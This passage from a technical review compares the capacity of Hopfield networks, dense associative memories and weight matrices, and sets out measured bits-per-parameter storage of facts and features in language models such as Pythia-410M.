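Negri, Lauditi and colleagues (2023), in *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model*, studied a simple case. They start with D features, each a random list of N values of +1 or −1. To make an example, they multiply each feature by a random, normally distributed coefficient, add the results and take the sign at each neuron:

ξᵢ(μ) = sign( Σ_k cₖ(μ) fₖᵢ ).

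Here fₖᵢ is the value of feature k at neuron i, and cₖ(μ) is its coefficient in example μ. Only the coefficients change from one example to the next. The network stores P examples with the ordinary Hebbian rule. Its behaviour depends on two loads: the number of examples per neuron (P/N) and the number of features per neuron (D/N).

With few features, the examples resemble one another. The overlap between two of them, as a fraction of a perfect match, has a mean of zero and a variance of about

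1/N + 4/(π²D).

The 1/N term comes from chance agreement and would also be present for independent patterns. The other term comes from the shared features. With 10,000 neurons and 300 features, this second term is 13.5 times as large as 1/N, so the examples produce far more crosstalk than independent patterns would.

### From stored examples to learned features

As the number of examples grows, the network passes through up to three phases. At first, each stored example is a stable state. Above a certain load, the examples are no longer stable, and the network settles into states that resemble neither examples nor features. Physicists call this a spin-glass phase. If D/N is below 0.138, a third phase follows in which the features are stable. The phase boundaries in the table come from solving the equations of Negri and colleagues for a network of 10,000 neurons.

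| Features D | Examples are stable up to | Features are stable from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 examples | 980 examples |
| 300 | 135 examples | 3,700 examples |
| 1,000 | 355 examples | 41,000 examples |
| Far more than 10,000 | 1,380 examples | Never |

With 300 features, the network can recall only a tenth as many examples as it could if the patterns were independent. If it stores 1,000 examples, it recalls neither the examples nor the features. At both limits for 300 features, about 3 per cent of neurons are wrong in the recalled state.

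Features become stable because of how the Hebbian rule averages over examples. The connection between neurons i and j adds up the products ξᵢ(μ)ξⱼ(μ). Over many examples the random coefficients average out, and the connection approaches

Jᵢⱼ ≈ (2P/(πD)) · (1/N) Σ_k fₖᵢ fₖⱼ.

Apart from the constant in front, this is the connection in a Hopfield network that has stored the D features as its patterns. The constant multiplies every input equally, so it does not change any neuron's sign. The features are therefore stable when D/N is below 0.138, the same condition as for ordinary patterns.

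With a limited number of examples, the coefficients do not average out completely. When the network is exactly in one of the feature states, the same kind of calculation as for independent patterns gives a crosstalk variance, relative to the squared signal, of

D/N + (π/2)·D/P + (π²/4)·D²/(NP).

The term D/N is the crosstalk from the other features, and the terms with P are sampling errors. For 300 features and 3,700 examples, the three terms are 0.030, 0.127 and 0.006, so most of the crosstalk comes from having too few examples. Even when D is much smaller than N, the network needs about nine examples per feature. This number grows without limit as D/N approaches 0.138.

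Simulations support the theory. At D/N = 0.03, networks started in a feature stayed close to it or left it when the equations predicted they would. Networks of 2,000 neurons retained examples at somewhat higher loads than predicted, but the gap narrowed in larger networks. As with Hopfield's network, the simplest replica calculation is not exact here.

A stable feature can still be hard to find. In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) point out that a network started in a random state usually ends in a spin-glass state. The network has to start near a feature to recall it, and no one knows how to choose such a starting state without information about the feature.

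### Recalling examples that the network never stored

Kalaj and colleagues also studied examples that each contain only a few features. They choose L of the D features at random, give each a coefficient of +1 or −1, and again take the sign of the sum. The features become stable at nearly the same number of examples whatever L is.

In tests on networks of 32,000 neurons, the stored examples were stable when there were few of them, became unstable as more were added, and became stable again after the network had learned the features. At about the same point, new examples made from the same features also became stable, so the network was no longer relying on its record of individual examples.

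A mixture of three features shows how this works. Suppose the network has learned the features and is in the state sign(f₁ + f₂ + f₃), so that each neuron takes the value that at least two of the three features give it. The state has an overlap of ½ with each feature, and the input to neuron i, apart from crosstalk, is

½(f₁ᵢ + f₂ᵢ + f₃ᵢ).

This input has the same sign as the neuron's current value, so it keeps the mixture stable unless crosstalk outweighs it. In a quarter of the neurons all three features agree and the input has size 3/2. In the rest it is only ½, half the signal a single feature would give, so less crosstalk is enough to destabilize a mixture. Mixtures of an even number of features are unstable because in some neurons the features cancel and leave no signal.

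With unlimited examples, the equations predict that mixtures of three features are stable up to 0.030 features per neuron, mixtures of five up to 0.016 and mixtures of seven up to 0.011. In a network of 10,000 neurons, these limits are about 300, 160 and 110 features, compared with 1,380 if only single features must be stable. With 250 features there are about 20 million mixtures of three, counting the choice of signs, and nearly all of them are examples the network has never stored.

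If the number of features per example, L, stays fixed as the network grows, the largest usable number of features is proportional to N. If every example contains all D features, it is proportional only to √N. In the analysis by Kalaj and colleagues, both results follow from the main crosstalk term, which is proportional to √(LD/N). Their simulations agree with these scalings. They also found that equations derived for training examples with all D features accurately predicted the behaviour of networks trained on examples with only a few, but they have no explanation for this.

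### Why a layer needs mixtures

In a classical associative memory, a stable mixture is an error because the network returns a blend of three patterns when given a damaged version of one. If the stored items are features and each example contains several, a blend of those features is the correct output.

A layer in superposition must also represent mixtures of features, because later layers may use all the active ones. The softmax memory of the previous section would keep the strongest feature and suppress the others. The mixture states of a Hopfield network keep several features at once, even in combinations that never occurred in training.

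A Hopfield network in this phase needs at least seven neurons per feature to recall single features, and 33 to recall mixtures of three features. It is therefore not in superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has dimensions.

The difference comes from how the two systems treat inactive features. One update of the Hopfield network in effect reads every feature from the current state and adds it back in proportion to its reading. An inactive feature has a small accidental reading of about 1/√N, and the contributions from all D features produce the crosstalk variance of D/N. In the autoencoder, only the active features add crosstalk, and the negative bias removes most of the inactive features' small readings.

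The mixture state also keeps hardly any information about how strongly each feature was active, because each neuron can only be +1 or −1. It does keep which features are present and their signs. An activation in superposition, by contrast, changes in proportion to each feature's value.

### Data points and features in the autoencoder

The superposition autoencoder also changes from representing examples to representing features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic trained it on a fixed set of examples instead of drawing new ones at every step. Each example had only a few active features out of 10,000 possible ones, and the narrow layer had two dimensions in the simplest experiments.

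When the training set was small, the activations of the training examples formed a regular polygon, while the feature directions showed no clear pattern. The feature directions formed the polygon when the training set was very large, and the examples' activations were then irregular. As the training set grew, the error on new inputs rose to a peak between these two sizes and then fell, a pattern known as double descent.

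The capacity for sparse items suggests why a small training set favours representing examples over features. The network processes one example at a time, so if each example has its own direction, exactly one item is active at a time. A layer can then distinguish very many items, even in two dimensions. Features are harder to represent because several are active in each example and interfere with one another. As the training set grows, there are eventually too many examples to tell apart, while each feature recurs in more of them, so representing features reduces the error more than representing examples does.

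Both systems store examples when trained on few of them and features when trained on many, but for different reasons. The Hopfield network adds every example to its connections by the same fixed rule, and features emerge because their coefficients average out. The autoencoder adjusts its weights to reduce reconstruction error, so it can learn whichever representation gives the lower error on its training set.

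The limits on features differ as well. In the Hopfield network, features never become stable if D/N is above 0.138, however many examples it stores. The autoencoder learns feature directions even with thousands of times more possible features than dimensions, and it can leave some features out. The systems also behave differently between the two regimes. In the spin-glass phase, the Hopfield network fails to recall even the stored examples, whereas the autoencoder's error peaks on new inputs. A formula for the transition in one system therefore cannot predict the transition in the other.

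### Keeping examples and concepts in one network

The networks described so far can no longer recall individual examples by the time they recall features. In *A Hopfield-like network with complementary encodings of memories*, Kang and Toyoizumi (2023) avoid this by encoding each example in two ways. They based the design on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, one part of which receives sparse, unrelated patterns through one pathway and denser, correlated patterns through another.

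Each example belongs to a concept and has a sparse code and a dense code. The sparse code is a random pattern with a small fraction of neurons active, unrelated to the codes of other examples. The dense code has half the neurons active and resembles the pattern of its concept, with a correlation of c. Two dense codes from the same concept therefore have a correlation of c². The network adds each example's sparse and dense codes with different weights and stores the result with a Hebbian rule. During recall, a high activation threshold favours the sparse code and a low one favours the dense code.

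Suppose the network has 10,000 neurons and ten concepts, c is 0.4, 1 per cent of neurons are active in each sparse code, and the sparse code has four times the weight of the dense one. The approximate formulas of Kang and Toyoizumi then give the following limits:

| What the network recalls | Examples stored per concept |
|---|---|
| Single examples from dense codes | Up to about 4 |
| Concepts from dense codes | From about 10 |
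| Single examples from sparse codes | Up to about 500 |

With between 10 and 500 examples per concept, the network can recall either the concept or its individual examples, depending on the threshold. The concept emerges much as features do in the random-features model. What the examples share adds up in the connections, while their differences partly cancel. When the examples are more closely correlated, fewer are needed for the concept to emerge, but the network can recall fewer of them individually from their dense codes.

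With the dense codes present, capacity also no longer keeps rising as the coding level falls. For these weights and small c, it peaks at a coding level of about 1.6 per cent. Below that level, sparser patterns interfere less with one another, but the dense codes overwhelm them more easily.

This arrangement uses both kinds of code to store both levels, so it does not show that a single code can keep examples apart and also extract what they share.

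### Counting combinations or components

Capacity can look enormous if mixtures of features count as memories. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* describes a memory whose visible neurons hold the pattern and whose hidden neurons each represent a component instead of a whole pattern. Each hidden neuron switches on or off according to its own threshold, so several can be active together, and a pattern is a sum of components.

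With N_h hidden neurons there are 2^(N_h) possible combinations, and all of them can be stable if the visible neurons greatly outnumber the hidden ones. With random connections, the crosstalk on a hidden neuron is at most about √(N_h/N_v), where N_v is the number of visible neurons. The crosstalk has to stay below ½ on every hidden neuron, as in a threshold readout of features.

This requires roughly 8N_h ln N_h visible neurons, which is the width 8k ln n found earlier for a linear readout with all errors below ½, with k = n because all n features may be active at once. A network with 50 hidden neurons needs about 1,600 visible ones, and then has about 10¹⁵ stable states.

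That number counts combinations of components, and the network has only 50 components. Each component takes one connection to every visible neuron, so the number of components grows in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. By the same count, a layer that can transmit 50 active features out of 10,000 has a capacity of 3 × 10¹³⁵. The network has far fewer components than visible neurons, so the components are not in superposition in the visible layer.

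The network also cannot store an arbitrary set of 10¹⁵ patterns. The 50 components determine all the stable states, and each state carries at most 50 bits. Every combination of hidden neurons is stable, so the network cannot distinguish stored patterns from others based on the combination alone. It can remove noise from the visible neurons because each hidden neuron averages over many of them, but if the noise switches on a wrong component, that component stays on.

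In experiments with images, training adjusted the components so that their sums approximated the images. A network with 784 visible and 50 hidden neurons assigned 57,913 distinct stable states to 60,000 handwritten digits. Another, with 3,072 visible and 500 hidden neurons, assigned 49,982 states to 50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both networks had fewer visible neurons than the estimate for random connections requires. New images often led to their own stable states, which preserved some of the images' individual details.

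To test how much the recalled images preserved, the researchers trained classifiers on them and tested the classifiers on recalled versions of new images. Accuracy was 98 per cent for digits, compared with 99 per cent for the original images, but only 56 per cent for photographs, compared with 88 per cent for the originals. The number of distinct stable states is therefore a poor guide to how much of each photograph the network can recall.

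The usual test of capacity may not apply when recall is meant to return several patterns. *Semantically-correlated memories in a dense associative model* (Burns, 2024) links patterns in a graph, so even random patterns can be related in meaning or order. The network compares its state with all the patterns through a softmax, as in the exponential memories, and then retrieves a mixture of the best matches and their neighbours in the graph. If the matches and neighbours both contribute positively, the network cannot recall a linked pattern without also partly recalling its neighbours.

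In a ring of 30 patterns, the balance between the two contributions determined how far recall spread, from the cued pattern alone to patterns about six steps away. Burns argues that the ordinary notion of capacity does not apply here, because capacity tests normally check whether the network returns to a single pattern, and that is not the aim. Burns suggests checking instead whether the final state overlaps more with the cued pattern than with any other.

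Burns's graph determines in advance which patterns appear together, whereas a layer in superposition has to represent whatever combination the input contains.

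## Language models: features per dimension and facts per weight

Testing the capacity formulas on a language model requires first estimating how many features it has, because no one has a list of them. In a Hopfield network, researchers choose the stored patterns, so they know the number. A second kind of measurement counts the facts that a language model stores in its weights, which is closer to what Hopfield and Gardner calculated.

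### Predicting what a narrow network loses

Sarkar and Deka applied the formula for features to distillation, in which a smaller network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Small students stop improving at some level of loss, whatever the training method, and Sarkar and Deka argue that this happens because the students are too narrow to hold all the teacher's features. In their account, a student of width m has room for m/(p ln(1/p)) features, keeps the most important ones and loses the others completely. The remaining loss is the sum, over the lost features, of each one's importance times its mean squared activation.

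The formula works only for sparse features. The product p ln(1/p) peaks at p = 1/e, or 0.37, so the formula never gives fewer than e, or about 2.7, features per dimension. For more active features, the result rises again, to 10.5 at p = 0.9. As a check, Donoho and Tanner's threshold for sparse optimization with non-negative values gives 1.4 features per dimension at p = 0.5, half of the formula's 2.9. At p = 0.1 the threshold gives 3.8 and the formula 4.3, and at p = 0.01 they give 19 and 22.

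The first test used the superposition autoencoder, with 10, 20 or 40 features, four activation probabilities between 0.01 and 0.2, and teachers 3, 5, 8 or 10 dimensions wide. In each of these 48 configurations, Sarkar and Deka trained students of every width up to the teacher's, from 20 random starting points. Over 140 comparisons, the predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.93.

A high correlation means that the formula ranks the losses well, but the predicted values could still be wrong. Sarkar and Deka claim a median accuracy above 93 per cent, yet they also report a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9 per cent, which would mean that predictions miss by almost the full size of the actual loss on average. The two figures can both be true if a few predictions are very far off, but 93.9 may instead be a mislabelled accuracy. They also call the predicted loss an upper bound in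 one place, although their theorem gives a lower bound.

The 312 combinations of configuration and student width provide fewer than 312 independent tests of the formula. The formula predicts zero loss when the student has room for every feature, and it predicts a loss above zero in 140 combinations. It ignores the teacher's width, so these 140 cases contain only 43 different predictions. At p = 0.01, where Sarkar and Deka report the best accuracy, the formula predicts zero loss in 74 of 78 combinations, so the agreement there mostly means that one or two dimensions are enough for a few dozen very sparse features.

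### Counting features in Pythia-410M

In a language model, the number of features and their activation probability must be measured. Sarkar and Deka trained sparse autoencoders with 32,768 units each on the activations of three layers of Pythia-410M, an openly available model whose layers are 1,024 dimensions wide, and treated the units as the model's features. In layer 12, 28,665 units were in use, meaning they activated more often than one time in 100,000. On average 218 of them were active at once, so p is about 0.008 and the formula gives 27 features per dimension. The critical width, at which all the features just fit, is then 1,065. For the other two layers, it is 1,147 and 1,186.

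These widths depend heavily on how the sparse autoencoder was set up. With n units in use and k active, the critical width equals k ln(n/k), so it is nearly proportional to k, which depends on a training penalty that discourages activity. Halving k would reduce the critical width to about 610, and doubling k would raise it to about 1,830. For layer 8, Sarkar and Deka give k as 235 in a table and as about 7,400 in the text. With the second value, the critical width would be 10,600.

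The number of units in use affects the critical width less, but that number is limited by the size of the autoencoder. An autoencoder with 32,768 units can find at most 32 features per dimension in this model, and about 95 per cent of the units were in use in layer 8. Units also don't necessarily correspond one-to-one to features. Shi and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several units. They also cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

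Taken at face value, the measurement contradicts the formula, which gives Pythia's layer room for 27,568 features, 1,097 fewer than the autoencoder found. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the teacher is in superposition, but superposition requires only that it have more than 1,024 features. A critical width above 1,024 would mean that the layer cannot hold its own features even with superposition. The gap is only 4 per cent, and a different penalty would move the critical width much further, so the comparison with 1,024 is weak evidence about the model.

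### Five students

Sarkar and Deka then distilled Pythia-410M into five students, all with the teacher's 24 layers. The measured loss in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token, which measures how much the student's predicted probabilities differ from the teacher's. The predicted loss is calculated from the importance of the lost features and has different units.

| Student width | Parameters | Features lost, by the formula | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
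|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 25,219 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 21,773 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 14,881 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 7,989 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 1,097 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The measured losses are in the predicted order. Sarkar and Deka multiply the prediction by 8.97 and add 0.623 to match the measured values. The fit explains 99.3 per cent of the variance, but it uses two adjustable numbers to fit only five points.

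At a width of 1,024, the constant accounts for almost the entire loss. Sarkar and Deka attribute the constant to the architecture, but this student has the same width, depth and vocabulary as the teacher, so a copy of the teacher's weights would have no loss. The loss must therefore come from incomplete training. Training was not quite finished for the narrowest student either, since its loss fell by another 2.8 per cent when training continued from 30,000 to 40,000 steps.

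Five points are too few to separate the effect of width from the constant. Sarkar and Deka also fit a power law with three adjustable parameters, 11.6·m^(−0.47) + 0.13, which matches the measurements slightly better. The width-dependent term makes up more than three quarters of the loss at width 1,024 in this fit, but almost none in the first.

Wider students also have more parameters, and larger networks usually imitate a teacher better for many reasons. A power of the parameter count, with no constant and without using the number of features, fits all five measured losses to within 9 per cent. Comparing students with different widths but the same number of parameters would be more informative.

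The account also predicts that particular features disappear from narrow students. Sarkar and Deka trained linear classifiers to read six properties from the activations, such as whether a text is French or contains code. At a width of 128, where the formula predicts that 88 per cent of the features are lost, accuracy changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They suggest that hundreds of features support each of these broad properties and that enough of them survive. But six properties fit into 128 dimensions without superposition, so the result is consistent with almost any theory. They leave the necessary test, checking individual features, for later work.

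### A weight matrix as an associative memory

Facts in weights are easier to count, because researchers can choose the facts and train a network on them. Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, modelled a weight matrix inside a language model as a memory for pairs. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) illustrates such pairs with countries and their capitals. Each country x has an input direction eₓ, and each capital y has an output direction u_y. Storing the pairs gives the matrix

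W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ,

where f(x) is the capital of x. Each term is an outer product, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th number in u and the j-th number in e. This is the Hebbian rule for pairs of patterns.

To find the capital of France, the network multiplies W by the direction for France. If all directions have length 1, the result is the direction for Paris plus crosstalk from every other pair. The crosstalk from each pair is proportional to the overlap between the directions for its country and France. The network then scores each capital by the overlap of its direction with the result and picks the highest.

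The number of pairs a matrix can store depends on how many of them share an answer. Cabannes and colleagues considered a small, fixed number of answers and found that an m × m matrix stores at most about m associations. With five answers, the scores depend on only five combinations of the rows of W, or 5m numbers, so most of the m² weights don't help. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) gave each input a different answer and found that the number of pairs grows in proportion to m², apart from logarithmic factors. The directions must overlap for this to work, because the matrix could store only m pairs if they were all at right angles.

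A Hopfield network with the same number of connections stores far fewer patterns because it must restore the correct value at every neuron, whereas this memory only has to pick one answer from a list.

When some facts occur much more often than others, storing them all equally can be a mistake. Cabannes and colleagues studied inputs whose frequency falls as a power of their rank. If the power is 2, a matrix of width m that stores only about the m most frequent pairs has an error proportional to 1/m. Storing every pair with a strength proportional to its frequency gives an error proportional to m^(−1/4), so a matrix sixteen times as wide only halves the error. The superposition autoencoder likewise leaves out rare features when it is too narrow.

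### How many facts fit exactly

The usual comparison of signal and crosstalk gives the capacity of the Hebbian matrix. Let P be the number of pairs, each with its own answer and with random directions, and let P be much larger than m. The right answer has an average score of 1 and a wrong one 0, and both vary with a variance of about P/m². The difference between them therefore has a variance of 2P/m². There are about P² such differences, and all of them stay positive only if P²·e^(−m²/(4P)) is below 1, that is, if

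m² > 8P ln P.

The best possible weights can store more pairs than the Hebbian rule. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that some matrix can store all the pairs if m² is above 2P ln P, and that none can if it is below. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* reached the same limit by calculating the Gardner volume. To make that calculation possible, the researchers gave each input its own independent set of wrong answers. They also explained why the best weights store more. Under the Hebbian rule, the scores of right answers vary widely, so some are too low while others are higher than necessary. The best weights raise every right score just above the largest wrong score, which is about √(2 ln P) standard deviations of the crosstalk.

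For a matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, these formulas give about 13,800 pairs for the Hebbian rule and 48,600 for the best weights. Real networks of moderate size exceed the 48,600 figure, because the formula approaches its limit slowly. A correction that Barnfield and colleagues propose but have not proved would raise the second figure to about 70,000.

The Hebbian rule does worse mainly because of the few facts with the worst crosstalk. If a small fraction of answers may be wrong, a typical right score only has to exceed the largest of its P wrong competitors, which again gives m² > 2P ln P in very large networks. Barnfield and colleagues use this in their proof by storing most facts with a Hebbian matrix and setting aside a small part of the width to correct those that come out wrong or nearly wrong. For sparse patterns, the Hebbian rule also matched Gardner's limit when a small fraction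 of errors was allowed.

Specifying one of P answers takes log₂ P bits, so the best weights store 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72, bits each, which is also Gardner's figure for sparse patterns. The Hebbian rule stores a quarter of that, 0.18 bits per weight, when every answer has to be right. With the proposed correction, the best 1,024 × 1,024 matrix would store about 1.07 bits per weight.

A looser criterion allows more facts but hardly changes the information. Barnfield and colleagues also asked how many pairs fit if the right answer only has to be among the top fraction r of all candidates. Their sufficient condition is that the right score exceeds the average of the scores in that top fraction. The limit is then

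P/m² = 1/c(κ),

where c is the function from Gardner's calculation and κ is the average of the top fraction r of a normal distribution. For the top 10 per cent, κ is 1.75 and the matrix stores 0.25 facts per weight. For the top 1 per cent, κ is 2.67 and it stores 0.12. Narrowing the answer down to a fraction r supplies log₂(1/r) bits, so the information is about 0.82 bits per weight in both cases.

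The information stored per weight also changes if the matrix is the product of two thinner ones, with a narrow layer between them. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* proves that if this layer is a quarter as wide as the input, the number of weights is halved but the limit on P ln P is still at least 0.31m², compared with 0.5m² for a single full matrix. This raises the information to at least 0.89 bits per weight.

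Nichani and colleagues proved that a network with a layer of nonlinear neurons can also store a number of facts nearly proportional to its number of weights. Their construction raises the overlaps between inputs to a higher power, as a dense associative memory does. The weights must still hold at least P log₂ M bits to store P random facts with M possible answers each, so the number of facts cannot grow faster than the information in the weights.

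### Bits per parameter in trained language models

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on sentences about invented people, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. One person's attributes hold 47.6 bits. In a set of ten million people, with 160 million possible names, each name adds four bits, so the whole set holds about 516 million bits. To find how many bits a model stored per parameter, they subtracted its remaining uncertainty about the names and attributes from the set's total, then divided by the number of parameters. This measure excludes the other words in the sentences.

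When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored a peak of about 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. Recall was nearly perfect when the facts required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Storing the facts about ten million people would thus take about 290 million parameters. Removing the transformer's feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the main store of facts, did not lower the bits stored per parameter.

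With only 100 appearances per fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training text contained no useful facts, the peak fell to a twentieth of its value without the extra text. Adding a special token to the start of each useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two. Unlike Gardner's limit, these figures therefore describe a combination of network, data and training.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain nothing to generalise from. They measured how much a model shortens the best description of its training data, and found 3.5 bits per parameter on average for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 for 32-bit numbers.

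This method does not require the model to reproduce any sequence. If training raises the probability of the correct token from 1/1,024 to 1/4, the model gains eight bits, although it would still choose a different token three times out of four. Nichani and colleagues observed such partial knowledge in a simplified transformer. Early in training, the model had learned which answers suit a type of question but not which one was correct, so it would answer a question about the capital of France with a random capital. In one experiment there were 32 answers, eight for each type of question. Learning which answers suited each type supplied two of the five bits needed for an answer, before the model could recall any facts. Allen-Zhu and Li exclude this kind of knowledge from their count for biographies by treating the lists of possible values, such as universities and cities, as known.

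| Memory | Success criterion | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian matrix, large-network limit | Every right answer ranks first | 0.18 |
| Best matrix, large-network limit | Every right answer ranks first | 0.72 |
| Biographies, 100 appearances (Allen-Zhu and Li) | Reduced uncertainty about names and attributes | 1 |
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances | The same | 2 |
| The same, weights rounded to 4 bits | The same | 0.7 |
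| Random tokens, 16-bit weights (Morris and colleagues) | Shorter description of the data | 3.5 |
| Random tokens, 32-bit weights | The same | 3.8 |

The trained models exceed 0.72 bits per weight, and those trained on random tokens also exceed the 2 bits per weight that Gardner's limit allows for balanced patterns. Both limits apply to a single layer of weights, so these results do not contradict them. A transformer has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, and training also adjusts the directions that represent the tokens. The theory of the weight matrix treats those directions as random and does not count them as storage. For 48,600 pairs in 1,024 dimensions, these directions take about 100 million numbers, 95 times as many as the matrix itself. A real network can use the same directions with many matrices, which reduces the number needed per matrix.

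The number of bits in the weights is the only limit that applies to every architecture. Rounding the weights to eight bits after training did not reduce the knowledge that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, so their models use about a quarter of what eight-bit weights could hold. Rounding to four bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter, though networks trained with four-bit weights from the start might do better. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, going from 16 to 32 bits increased capacity by only about 9 per cent.

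*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the measurements as 2 to 4 bits per parameter and uses factual capacity to estimate models' unpublished parameter counts. That range alone makes the estimates uncertain by a factor of two, and the results of Allen-Zhu and Li suggest another factor of two if the facts were rare in the training data.

### What one activation holds

Facts stay in the weights regardless of the current text, while an activation lasts for one input and has to carry what the next layers need to process it. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with Pythia's 405 million parameters could store about 810 million bits. One activation in layer 12 carries far less. If the sparse autoencoder's units are taken as features, specifying which 218 of 28,665 are active takes about 1,800 bits, or 1.8 bits per dimension.

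The number of features does not determine the number of facts either. If a country moves its capital to a city that the network already represents, learning the new fact requires changing some weights but not adding a feature.

The two capacities do affect each other when the network looks up a fact. The limit of 48,600 pairs applies when the activation contains only the direction for France. If nine irrelevant features are also active, each as strongly as France, the crosstalk variance is about ten times as large and the matrix can hold only about a tenth as many facts. In the transformer that Nichani and colleagues constructed, attention selects the words that name the subject and the type of question, and ignores the rest of the text, before the activation reaches the weights that hold the facts.
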